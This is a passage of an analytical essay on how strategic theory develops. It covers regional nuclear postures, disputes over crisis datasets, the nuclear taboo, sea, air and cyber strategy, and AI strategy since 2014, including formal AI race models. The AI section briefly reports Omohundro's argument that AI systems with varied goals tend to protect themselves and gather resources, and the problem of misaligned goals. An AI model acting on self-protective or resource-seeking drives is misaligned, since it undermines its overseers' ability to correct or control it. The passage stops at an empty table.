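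His evidence is stronger on the spread of weapons than on their use. Dozens of countries could have built a bomb and did not. But 25 years without a nuclear attack is weaker evidence, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, there would have been a 78 per cent chance of no attack in that time. Some of the trends he relied on have also reversed. He counted 260 Chinese warheads in 2017, and China had more than 600 by 2024. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the kind of preventive attack that writers on the second nuclear age had predicted.

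### Three ways to use a small arsenal

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, found that regional powers chose their nuclear strategies for fairly clear reasons, though Bracken had found it hard to imagine defence intellectuals in Iran or Pakistan debating strategy around computer models. Narang's book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) classified these powers by what they wanted their weapons to do rather than by how many they had.

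| Posture | Purpose of the weapons | Narang's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To make a powerful patron, usually the United States, step in during a crisis | Israel until 1990, Pakistan until 1998, South Africa |
| Assured retaliation | To survive a nuclear attack and strike back | China, India, Israel since 1991 |
| Asymmetric escalation | To stop a conventional attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons first | France, Pakistan since 1998 |

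Narang also explained how states choose a posture. A state with a dependable patron adopts the catalytic posture. A state with no patron and a stronger enemy nearby adopts asymmetric escalation. For other states, the choice depends on whether civilian leaders trust the army with nuclear weapons and on what the country can afford. This theory explained eight of his nine cases. In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of the book, Andrew Coe offers a simpler version that leaves out domestic politics and does just as well. It gets Israel after 1991 right, which Narang's theory does not, but gets France after 1991 wrong.

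Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, compared how often states with each posture became involved in armed conflicts and how far those conflicts escalated. His most important claim was that only asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks, and that assured retaliation did not prevent even intense conventional fighting. If this is right, a secure second strike does less for a regional power than many Cold War theorists would have expected.

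South Asia provided a closer comparison, because Pakistan changed its nuclear posture in 1998 and India did not. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) used this change to isolate the effect of posture. India moved troops towards Pakistan in the crises of 1986–87 and 1990, when Pakistan had a catalytic posture. After the change, India was more cautious during the Kargil war of 1999, after an attack on its parliament in 2001, and after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008. India's own posture did not stop Pakistan from supporting militants or sending soldiers out of uniform into Kargil.

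The contrast is weaker than it looks. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, pointed out that India did not invade in the earlier crises either. He thought it was too much to expect nuclear weapons to stop a country from moving troops within its own territory. A catalytic posture should also be judged by whether the patron helps, and the United States did resupply Israel during the 1973 war.

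The statistical result has a different problem. Coe noted that a dangerous neighbour affects both a state's choice of posture and its chance of being attacked, and Narang's calculations did not separate these effects. The sample is also very small, since only France and Pakistan adopted asymmetric escalation. France had NATO allies and no hostile neighbour after the Cold War, so its posture may have had little to do with why nobody attacked it.

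Later events suggest that the posture deters invasion better than it deters smaller attacks. India bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 it struck several Pakistani air bases, but it did not send in its army either time.

Asymmetric escalation also has a drawback that Narang recognised. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, a paper on nuclear command and control, explains that a state using nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack may have to let officers in the field fire them without orders from the top. Suppose this posture halves the chance of a crisis, from 20 to 10 per cent a year, but raises the chance that a crisis turns nuclear from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The yearly risk of nuclear war then doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, even though the posture deters more attacks. For this reason, Alexandre Debs, the third reviewer, warned against recommending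 the posture. He traced the trade-off to Schelling.

### Terrorists and "rogue" states

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's administration doubted that threats could deter terrorists or "rogue" states, its term for hostile governments such as North Korea's and Iran's. The research that followed went beyond Jervis's three waves, and *The Fourth Wave in Deterrence Theory* (Knopf, 2008) gave it its name.

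Nearly all of these researchers concluded that deterrence was still useful, even against terrorists, though few expected it to be reliable. The threat of retaliation means little to someone planning to die, so the researchers looked for other ways to make attacks less worthwhile. Suppose a group values a successful attack at 100 and expects to lose 20 in money, people and exposure by attempting one. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the expected gain is 50, so the attack is worthwhile. If better security cuts the chance to 15 per cent, the expected gain falls to 15 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. This reasoning applies Snyder's 1959 concept of deterrence by denial, earlier applied to the defence of West Germany, to targets such as airports.

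Other proposals focused on who could be threatened. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND argued in 2002 that a terrorist network includes financiers, suppliers and protectors, many of whom have homes, businesses and reputations to lose. A government may be able to deter these supporters even if it can't deter the bomber.

The least familiar idea was deterrence by de-legitimization, which the political scientist Alex Wilner began to develop in 2011 and describes in a chapter of Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*. Islamic law generally treats suicide as a sin, so Al-Qaeda had to persuade its supporters that the law permitted suicide attacks. If respected clerics convinced those supporters otherwise, the group could lose recruits and money by carrying out an attack. In the example above, the value of a success might fall from 100 to 30, and a 50 per cent chance of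 success would no longer justify an attack.

Knopf's assessment was positive. He thought the most important result was a broader concept of deterrence that included non-nuclear and even non-military influence. But he thought researchers had not worked out the trade-offs between their recommendations. For example, threatening a community that shelters militants might frighten some of its members into withdrawing support, but it might also confirm the militants' account of their enemy and so undo efforts to delegitimize the militants.

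Wilner goes much further and calls the fourth wave "a golden era of creative thought". He cites work on piracy, organised crime and cyberattacks as well as terrorism, and reports that some scholars already see a fifth wave. He shows convincingly that this research is varied. But he helped to create it, and much of his evidence is that scholars applied deterrence to new subjects, which they could do without changing the concept much. De-legitimization did change the concept, but made it less clear, because if persuading people that an attack is immoral counts as deterrence, it is hard to say which forms of influence do not.

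### Do nuclear weapons win crises?

Other scholars collected large numbers of cases to try to measure the effects of nuclear weapons. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two such studies that seemed to contradict each other.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that the state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. The case for damage limitation relies on the same reasoning. He found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win crises.

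In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied only compellence, such as demands that another state give up territory. They found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They argued that nuclear weapons are little use for seizing territory, and that a state carrying out a nuclear threat would lose more than most demands are worth.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
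|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear states, counted as 52 observations | More than 200 threats, 1918–2001 |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenals with smaller ones | States that have nuclear weapons with states that do not |
| What counts as success | Winning the crisis | Getting the target to meet a demand |
| Result | The larger arsenal helps | Nuclear weapons make no clear difference |

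The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* gives the success rates from Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book as 20 per cent for threats by nuclear states and 32 per cent for threats by other states. This difference is not strong evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The nuclear states had only ten successes, which implies about 50 threats. With samples of this size, a gap of 12 percentage points would appear by chance about once in 13 tries.

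In a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) argued that the other dataset must be wrong because the results drawn from it were so implausible. In those results, neither conventional military strength nor the stakes of a dispute predicted who would win, and some tests even suggested that weakness was an advantage.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that scholars should judge a dataset by how it was collected. They added that conventional strength did not predict success in Kroenig's results either. A strange result justifies checking a dataset, but Kroenig needed to show which cases were wrong.

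Their own criticisms of his data were more specific. He had counted the Cuban missile crisis twice, as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. Suppose the side with the larger arsenal wins 13 of 20 crises. If arsenal size made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 26 per cent of the time. Counting every crisis twice adds no information, but it turns the result into 26 of 40 and lowers that figure to about 8 per cent.

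Kroenig had also compared each pair of states separately. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union got its way against a better-armed United States. But the Soviet Union had more warheads than Britain or France, so the crisis produced four observations in favour of his theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted the American arsenal as protecting its allies, the effect of superiority disappeared. They also objected that some of his cases involved no coercion. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union complained. Kroenig counted this as an American victory, though the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union.

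Different datasets seem to explain a lot of the disagreement. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior data, which do not separate deterrence from compellence, as *Militarized Compellent Threats* explains. Beardsley and Asal (2009) used the same data and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no such advantage in their data. Both results could be true if nuclear weapons help a state keep what it has but not take what it wants, as Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence would suggest.

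Success rates are also a poor measure of power, because strong states may ask for more. In an example from a post on Duck of Minerva, one state demands 90 per cent of what is in dispute and another demands 30 per cent. Each succeeds half the time, but the first state gets three times as much.

Governments also choose which crises to enter. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) counted 30 per cent of attempts at nuclear compellence as successes. They argue that a state that expects to lose usually avoids the crisis, so the crises that happen are between well-matched opponents and the size of their arsenals won't predict the winner. A nuclear advantage should matter more when a threat comes as a surprise, because the target has had no chance to stay out.

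Better statistics could do little about the shortage of cases. Higgins, Dezzani Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability, Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having forces able to survive an attack mattered more than having the larger arsenal. They advised against drawing strong conclusions even from this, because the sample was small and the result depended on the model. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that findings also conflict because different crises work in different ways. If so, an average over Cuba, Kargil and Congo may not describe any of them.

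*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) used the same methods to test Snyder's 1965 paradox, that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller wars more likely. It found some support for the idea, as several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher chance of conventional conflict.

### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald and others have argued that a moral taboo, not just fear of retaliation, helps explain this. In *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics*, Smetana and Wunderlich (2021) describe the debate as reaching its third generation. Survey experiments supplied much of the new evidence.

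In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to read a mock news story that compared a nuclear strike with a conventional one on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent, about half did. This suggests that more than a third of the people who rejected the nuclear strike in the first case did so for practical reasons, not moral ones.

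Sagan and Valentino tested a harder case in 2017. Their survey described a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to force a surrender. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about the same share approved when it would kill 2 million.

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that ordinary Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about whether a president would order it. Respondents answered a hypothetical question after a few minutes' reading, with no allies, generals or foreign governments to argue with them, and some may have been inclined to support a president in wartime. Officials could also continue to observe a taboo after it had weakened among voters.

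### A third nuclear age

By the 2020s great-power rivalry had returned, and some writers began to describe a third nuclear age. Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala argued in 2021 that its main feature was non-nuclear technology that could threaten nuclear forces, such as accurate conventional missiles, cyberattacks and better missile defences. Others use the phrase more loosely. In December 2024 Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of the British armed forces, used it for a period with several nuclear rivalries at once, disruptive technology and hardly any arms control.

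James Acton argued in 2018 that nuclear and conventional forces had become "entangled", a problem Cold War strategists had only partly considered. For example, some American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also help to defend against conventional missiles. In a conventional war, China might attack these satellites to get its missiles through, and Washington might think China was preparing a nuclear strike. Washington's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack could then rise above Ellsberg's critical risk, the level at which striking first seems better than waiting, without either government intending it.

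Much of the rest is familiar. The Claremont Review of Books essay proposes questions for an era in which great-power rivalry has returned and the problems of the second nuclear age remain. It asks whether a country can protect distant allies with nuclear threats, whether a nuclear war could stay limited, and whether the balance of terror is delicate. Strategists had asked all of these questions by 1960. The essay admits that they may seem stale to Cold War veterans, who discussed them exhaustively without resolving them.

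### New concepts or new uses?

The nuclear taboo probably counts as a core idea, although Schelling had already treated "no nuclear weapons" as a limit that both sides could recognise. Narang's nuclear postures may count too. Assured retaliation was an old idea and asymmetric escalation described NATO's Cold War strategy, but earlier theorists had paid little attention to states that use nuclear weapons mainly to influence their patron. Entanglement and latent deterrence are also candidates. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* develops latent deterrence into a theory of how a country that could build a bomb can gain influence before it has one.

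That makes about four ideas in three decades, compared with eleven in the eight years from 1954 to 1961. The comparison is a little unfair to recent work, which has had less time to become unavoidable, but the field would still be on a plateau even if the true number were twice as high.

The revival did more to improve the evidence. Scholars compared countries that Cold War theorists had mostly ignored, and published their data so that rival scholars could check it for mistakes. Good Authority's *What New Academic Research Can Teach Us About Nuclear Weapons* describes "parallel renaissances" in history and political science that, unfortunately, happened largely in isolation from each other. This isolation was a loss because a historian of the Berlin crisis could have told the statisticians that Britain and France did not face Moscow alone.

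New opponents were not enough to bring new ideas back to the pace of the 1950s. This fits the view that strategists had already found most of the main ideas, but it does not rule out the institutional explanation, since no one built an equivalent of the 1955 RAND to study Pakistan or al-Qaeda. It also fits the view that new concepts depend partly on new technology. Acton's argument about entanglement relied on satellites and accurate conventional weapons that strategists in 1960 had no reason to consider.

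## Do other strategic fields rise fast and then level off?

Nuclear strategy might be a special case, since its weapons appeared suddenly and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Sea power, air power and cyber strategy are useful comparisons because events have tested their theories much more directly.

### Sea power

Alfred Thayer Mahan, who taught at the US Naval War College, published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* in 1890. He used the wars of 1660 to 1783 to argue that countries grow powerful by controlling seaborne trade, and that they win control by massing their battleships and beating the enemy's main fleet. The British historian Julian Corbett thought fleet battles were less important. In *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911) he defined command of the sea as control of the routes across it, which a navy could sometimes get without destroying the enemy's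 fleet.

The First World War began three years later. The British and German battle fleets met at full strength only once, at Jutland in 1916. Britain lost more ships and more than twice as many men, but it kept control of the North Sea and continued to blockade Germany. This outcome fits Corbett's theory better than Mahan's.

Neither Mahan nor Corbett foresaw what submarines would do. Mahan thought attacks on merchant ships could not decide a war, and Corbett thought no country would accept the disgrace of sinking a merchant ship with everyone on board. In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Britain then adopted convoys, though Corbett had doubted they were still worthwhile.

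Naval officers kept reading both men after aircraft carriers had replaced battleships. The Pacific war gave each some support. The American victory at Midway in 1942 was close to what Mahan had recommended, but American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost, in the kind of campaign he had dismissed.

### Air power between the wars

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that nothing could stop a large fleet of bombers. He expected them to attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas until terrified civilians made their government give in. Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School preferred factories as targets. By the mid-1930s they were teaching that a modern economy depended on a few vital industries, which bombers flying high in daylight could destroy without fighter escorts.

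On 14 October 1943 the US Army Air Forces sent 291 bombers to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60 of them. If the force had lost a fifth of its bombers on every mission, a crew would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving its 25 missions. The Americans largely stopped flying bombers deep into Germany until long-range fighters could escort them.

After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a large government study, found that German arms production had roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 despite the bombing. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets had landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Bombing lowered civilian morale, but people kept working. The raids on ball-bearing factories had no measurable effect on essential war production. But attacks on oil cut output from Germany's synthetic fuel plants from 316,000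 tons a month in the spring of 1944 to 17,000 in September.

So the war refuted Douhet's claim about morale and the school's claim about unescorted bombers, but the idea that an economy has vital points survived. The atomic bomb then changed the argument, because losing a fifth of the bombers was ruinous when it took hundreds of them to damage a factory, but not when a single bomber could destroy a city. In 1946 Brodie claimed that no defence would be good enough, which was close to Douhet's claim about defence.

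The hope of winning wars by frightening civilians has also persisted despite the evidence against it. The political scientist Robert Pape, who studied coercive bombing in the 1990s, attributed its appeal to bureaucratic interests and politicians' wish for cheap solutions. A Carnegie Endowment paper applies his findings to Ukraine, where Russia spent nearly a decade trying to wear down the public's will with cyberattacks and propaganda, with little success.

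### Cyber strategy starts with deterrence

Cyber strategy has no single founding book. RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt published the essay "Cyberwar Is Coming!" in 1993. By about 2010, much of the debate in Washington was about deterrence. The Council on Foreign Relations cites as an example a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, which opens with an attack on the American power grid and ends with the pillars of cyber deterrence.

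Deterrence fitted the subject badly. Victims often can't tell quickly who attacked them, and most attacks are too small to justify a serious response. Suppose a stolen aircraft design is worth 10 to the thief, and retaliation would cost the thief 100. If the victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the thief, and then a 10 per cent chance of retaliating, the thief's expected loss is 5, so the theft is worthwhile. Perfect attribution would raise the expected loss only to 10, the same as the gain. Better attribution would therefore not have solved the problem unless governments also became more willing to retaliate.

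Nuclear threats also have to prevent nuclear attacks, which have never happened between nuclear powers, while cyber threats would have to prevent attacks that happen every day. A government can't easily demonstrate a cyberweapon, because an enemy that learns how it works can fix the flaw it exploits.

In the mid-2010s hackers stole millions of records from the US government's personnel office, got into White House networks and destroyed computers at Sony Pictures. C4ISRNET's *Two years in, how has a new strategy changed cyber operations* (2019) describes how strict rules kept the Pentagon's cyber teams from hitting back. One senator said the Pentagon had gone five years without an offensive operation.

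### Persistent engagement

In 2017 Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that deterrence was the wrong model for cyberspace. They later developed their alternative, cyber persistence theory, with Emily Goldman. In the briefing *Cyber Persistence and National Security* (2023), Fischerkeller explained how it differs from nuclear strategy. He said that nuclear security "rests in the mind of your adversary", who must decide not to attack. In cyberspace, he argued, opponents never stop, so a state is secure only if it keeps the initiative and continually exploits weaknesses.

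States do this mostly through small gains that the victim discovers too late to prevent. The examples in War on the Rocks include North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, Russia's theft of data from the Democratic National Committee, and the American and Israeli sabotage of Iranian centrifuges.

The government took up the idea quickly. In 2018 the Pentagon made Cyber Command, its organisation for cyberspace operations, a unified combatant command. According to Schneider's *Persistent Engagement* (2019), the command then announced a strategy of that name. Fischerkeller, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, noted that the strategy was consistent with what he and Harknett had argued a year earlier. A related policy, "defend forward", sends American teams into foreign networks to find and disrupt attackers early. A deputy commander described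 it as "getting into the space of our adversaries" (Department of Defense, 2021).

The theory was also supposed to make cyberspace more stable. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, called rivalry short of armed conflict an "agreed competition". States would discover its limits by acting and watching how others reacted, much as Schelling thought enemies could settle on limits in war without negotiating. So cyber strategists had replaced one idea from the nuclear golden age partly with another.

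### What eight years of evidence show

In the best recent assessment, *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Healey and Snyder find no obvious fall in hostile activity since 2018 and think the consequences of cyberattacks keep getting worse. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of operations but no case in which an adversary backed down. The command's head, Joshua Rudd, told the Senate in April 2026 that it was still in daily contact with state-sponsored hackers, who were targeting critical infrastructure in the United States.

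Healey and Snyder also doubt the mechanism. Schelling's 1958 model of surprise attack, in which disturbances either die out or grow, helps explain why. If each side answers every ten hostile operations with eight, the exchange dies out. But if both mean to answer in kind and each overestimates the other's last move by a fifth, ten operations lead to 12, then to more than 14, and the exchange keeps growing. Such misreadings happen. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American attacks on Russia.

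Attacks haven't fallen, but that doesn't prove that persistent engagement failed, because they might have been even worse without it and much of the evidence is secret. Still, its supporters predicted growing stability, which ought to be visible by now, and Healey had asked in 2018 for criteria and a deadline for judging the theory. *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026), written by the theory's originators, points out that it now permeates many countries' cyber strategies, which is good evidence of its influence but not of its success.

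The theory might also work better in a milder rivalry. Healey and Snyder think limited competition can be fairly stable if neither side wants to dominate, but a senior Pentagon official has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Healey and Jervis argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. These operations can relieve pressure in calm times by giving leaders an alternative to force, but they can set off a conflict in tense times. If so, some of the calm that advocates credited to constant contact may have come from good relations between the great powers.

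Healey and Snyder's own example of success is diplomatic. From 2013 the Obama administration pressed China at every level to stop stealing commercial secrets, and the thefts fell steeply. But the improvement did not last, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

War has been a harder test of the claim that cyberattacks would transform fighting, and Healey (2025), in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?*, finds that this transformation is still distant. One reason, according to Maschmeyer (2022) in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, is that cyber operations rely on secretly exploiting someone else's system. An attacker who wants quick results or a bigger effect has less control and is more likely to be discovered, so the operations work worst when the goals are important and urgent.

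Deterrence has returned to the debate, and cyber strategists are still arguing, as they were in 2017, about whether to deter attackers or disrupt them. In September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argued in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent it needs against Chinese hacking. The same month, DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that a forthcoming strategy would emphasise offensive operations.

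### What levelling off seems to follow

| Field | Core ideas | What tested them | Technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea power | 1890–1911 | Two world wars | Submarines and aircraft transformed naval war |
| Air power | 1921 to the mid-1930s | The Second World War | Atomic bombs, then guided weapons |
| Nuclear strategy | 1946–65, mostly 1954–61 | Crises, but no nuclear war | Missiles and submarines stayed central |
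| Cyber strategy | 1993–2018, many of them borrowed | Daily intrusions and the war in Ukraine | Still changing quickly |

Stable technology is one of the four explanations for the nuclear slowdown, but a field can plateau without it. Ships have changed enormously since 1911, but naval officers still argue in terms that Mahan and Corbett would recognise. Cyber technology has never been stable, yet cyber strategists have produced few core ideas of their own.

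A field can also level off when its theories do get tested, although a lack of tests does seem to affect how long a theory keeps its authority. The historian Hew Strachan argues in *Strategy in Theory; Strategy in Practice* that theory prevailed during the Cold War because the war never turned hot, so events never overrode the plans. The bombing of Germany did test air power theory. But air power theorists had worked out their main ideas several years before the bombing began, so the test can't explain why they were already producing fewer new ones.

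A failed test also doesn't always end a burst of ideas. Heavy losses of bombers over Germany led mainly to practical changes, such as fighter escorts and a focus on oil. In cyber strategy, the poor fit of deterrence prompted persistence theory.

In these fields, a few people worked out some large ideas about a new way of fighting, and later writers mostly refined, combined or revived them. This pattern modestly supports the view that nuclear strategists slowed down because they had already found most of the main ideas. Cyber strategy fits it least well, because attention to it grew much faster than the number of new concepts.

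### Which research lasts

Counting new terms would hide any levelling off, because strategists keep coining them. Libiseller and Michaels (2023), in their *Introduction to the special issue* on fashions in strategic studies, list "network-centric warfare", "hybrid warfare", "grey zone" and many others. They find that such labels usually last for years rather than decades, and that the idea underneath is often old. Academic interest in "cyber warfare", for example, declined even as governments became more interested in cyberspace, a trend that Zilincik and Duyvesteyn (2023) set out to explain in *Strategic studies and cyber warfare*.

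Lawrence Freedman, the historian of nuclear strategy, closes the same issue with a mixed verdict on strategic research. He thinks much of it may not last, because interest in a topic surges and fades, speculation leads nowhere, or a large project reaches a banal conclusion. He also values, among other things, insight into how organisations and states behave, concepts that help people think about many issues, and well-timed policy advice.

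His list fits the older fields well. Corbett's idea of controlling sea routes has outlasted his forecast about merchant ships, and a Cato Institute paper has used his principles to argue for restraint in cyberspace. Wohlstetter's idea of the second strike also outlasted his forecasts. But research can be valuable without lasting, since good policy advice may become outdated quickly.

### Four remembered fields

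These four fields weren't chosen at random, so the fact that all four levelled off is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would be in a random sample, where it would happen about 6 per cent of the time if only half of all strategic fields levelled off. People remember Mahan and Douhet because they had striking ideas early, which makes whatever followed look slow. Poison gas caused about a million casualties in the First World War, but no theorist of chemical warfare became nearly as famous. A field that added ideas steadily for a century might not have a golden age to write about.

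The four fields also borrowed from one another. Douhet's "command of the air" echoed the naval phrase "command of the sea", Brodie was a naval historian before he wrote about the atomic bomb, and cyber strategists started from theories of nuclear deterrence. Their similar histories may partly reflect this borrowing, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than four independent cases would be.

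## How has AI strategy developed since 2014?

AI strategists borrowed some ideas from nuclear strategy, but their main ideas came from elsewhere. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed such ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014) and brought them to a much wider audience. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain lasting control of the future, and that its makers might fail to give it the goals they intended, a problem now called alignment.

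Bostrom was much less sure what to do about it. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who wanted more research on strategy, quote him as saying that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". For example, publishing AI research might help people make AI safe or help more companies join a race.

### Disentangling the questions

In a 2017 post, Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called for "disentanglement research", by which he meant turning a vague, tangled problem into questions that other people could work on. Readers asked what this looked like in practice, and someone suggested Bostrom and Thomas Schelling as models in reply.

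Another reader doubted that this was the right skill. He wrote that if ten clever outsiders theorised about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience could refute them in minutes. The objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear war, because plenty of people already know how technology companies and government departments work.

Allan Dafoe, also at Oxford, published a research agenda in 2018 that divided the subject into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the institutions needed for ideal governance. It gave newcomers a list of questions but few answers. In 2022 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas still considered the field partly pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members had not agreed on common questions and methods. His literature review *Advanced AI governance* found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting proposals.

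Rozendal and colleagues had expected a slow start because they thought the value of research in a field follows an S-curve. Progress is slow while the concepts are confused, speeds up once the main questions are clear, and slows again when researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. Nuclear strategy fits this curve fairly well, but researchers partway along it can't easily tell how much of it is left.

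### The racing model

The field had a simple formal model before Bostrom's book. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

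The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but the team bears this cost only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

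s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would both choose complete safety. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent. Adding teams doesn't increase the benefit of cutting corners, but each team risks less by doing so, because its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 would lower the five teams' risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

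Knowing more about rivals can also raise the danger. Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could match its score with a safety level of 0.2, and would prefer some chance of success to losing. So the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could draw level only by abandoning all precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

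These are the chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

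### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and the highest score always wins. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with a series of rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback of their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. The more decisive the race, the less luck matters. A lead of half a point might give a 73 per cent chance of winning in a fairly indecisive race and a 99 per cent chance in a very decisive one. They found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and this usually outweighs the added danger when they learn that they are close.

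Recent models differ on whether self-interest can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because each faces the same risk whoever goes first. If a player faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe either way, only the prize affects its decision. But if its own restraint would cut the chance to 2 per cent, the size of the catastrophe also affects its decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

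*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how both outcomes are possible. In its model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race and 10 per cent if they keep pace with safety research. The firms would both prefer to slow down together only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Even when the risk is above this threshold, each firm may keep racing because the other does.

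Fudenberg and Koh also conclude that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy had looked safer in the 2013 model because the teams could not respond to one another.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the race. In his main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. His results therefore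 show how much a common limit might achieve if these assumptions are right, but are not evidence that they are.

### The rival strategies

By 2024 most proposals fell into three groups, which favored cooperative development, national advantage or a moratorium. The choice among them depended heavily on how hard alignment would be and how soon powerful AI would arrive. For example, winning a race would have no value if both sides would lose control of the AI they built. Some strategists have since proposed threats of sabotage (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM), and two further positions became prominent in 2026.

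| Strategy | Main step | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
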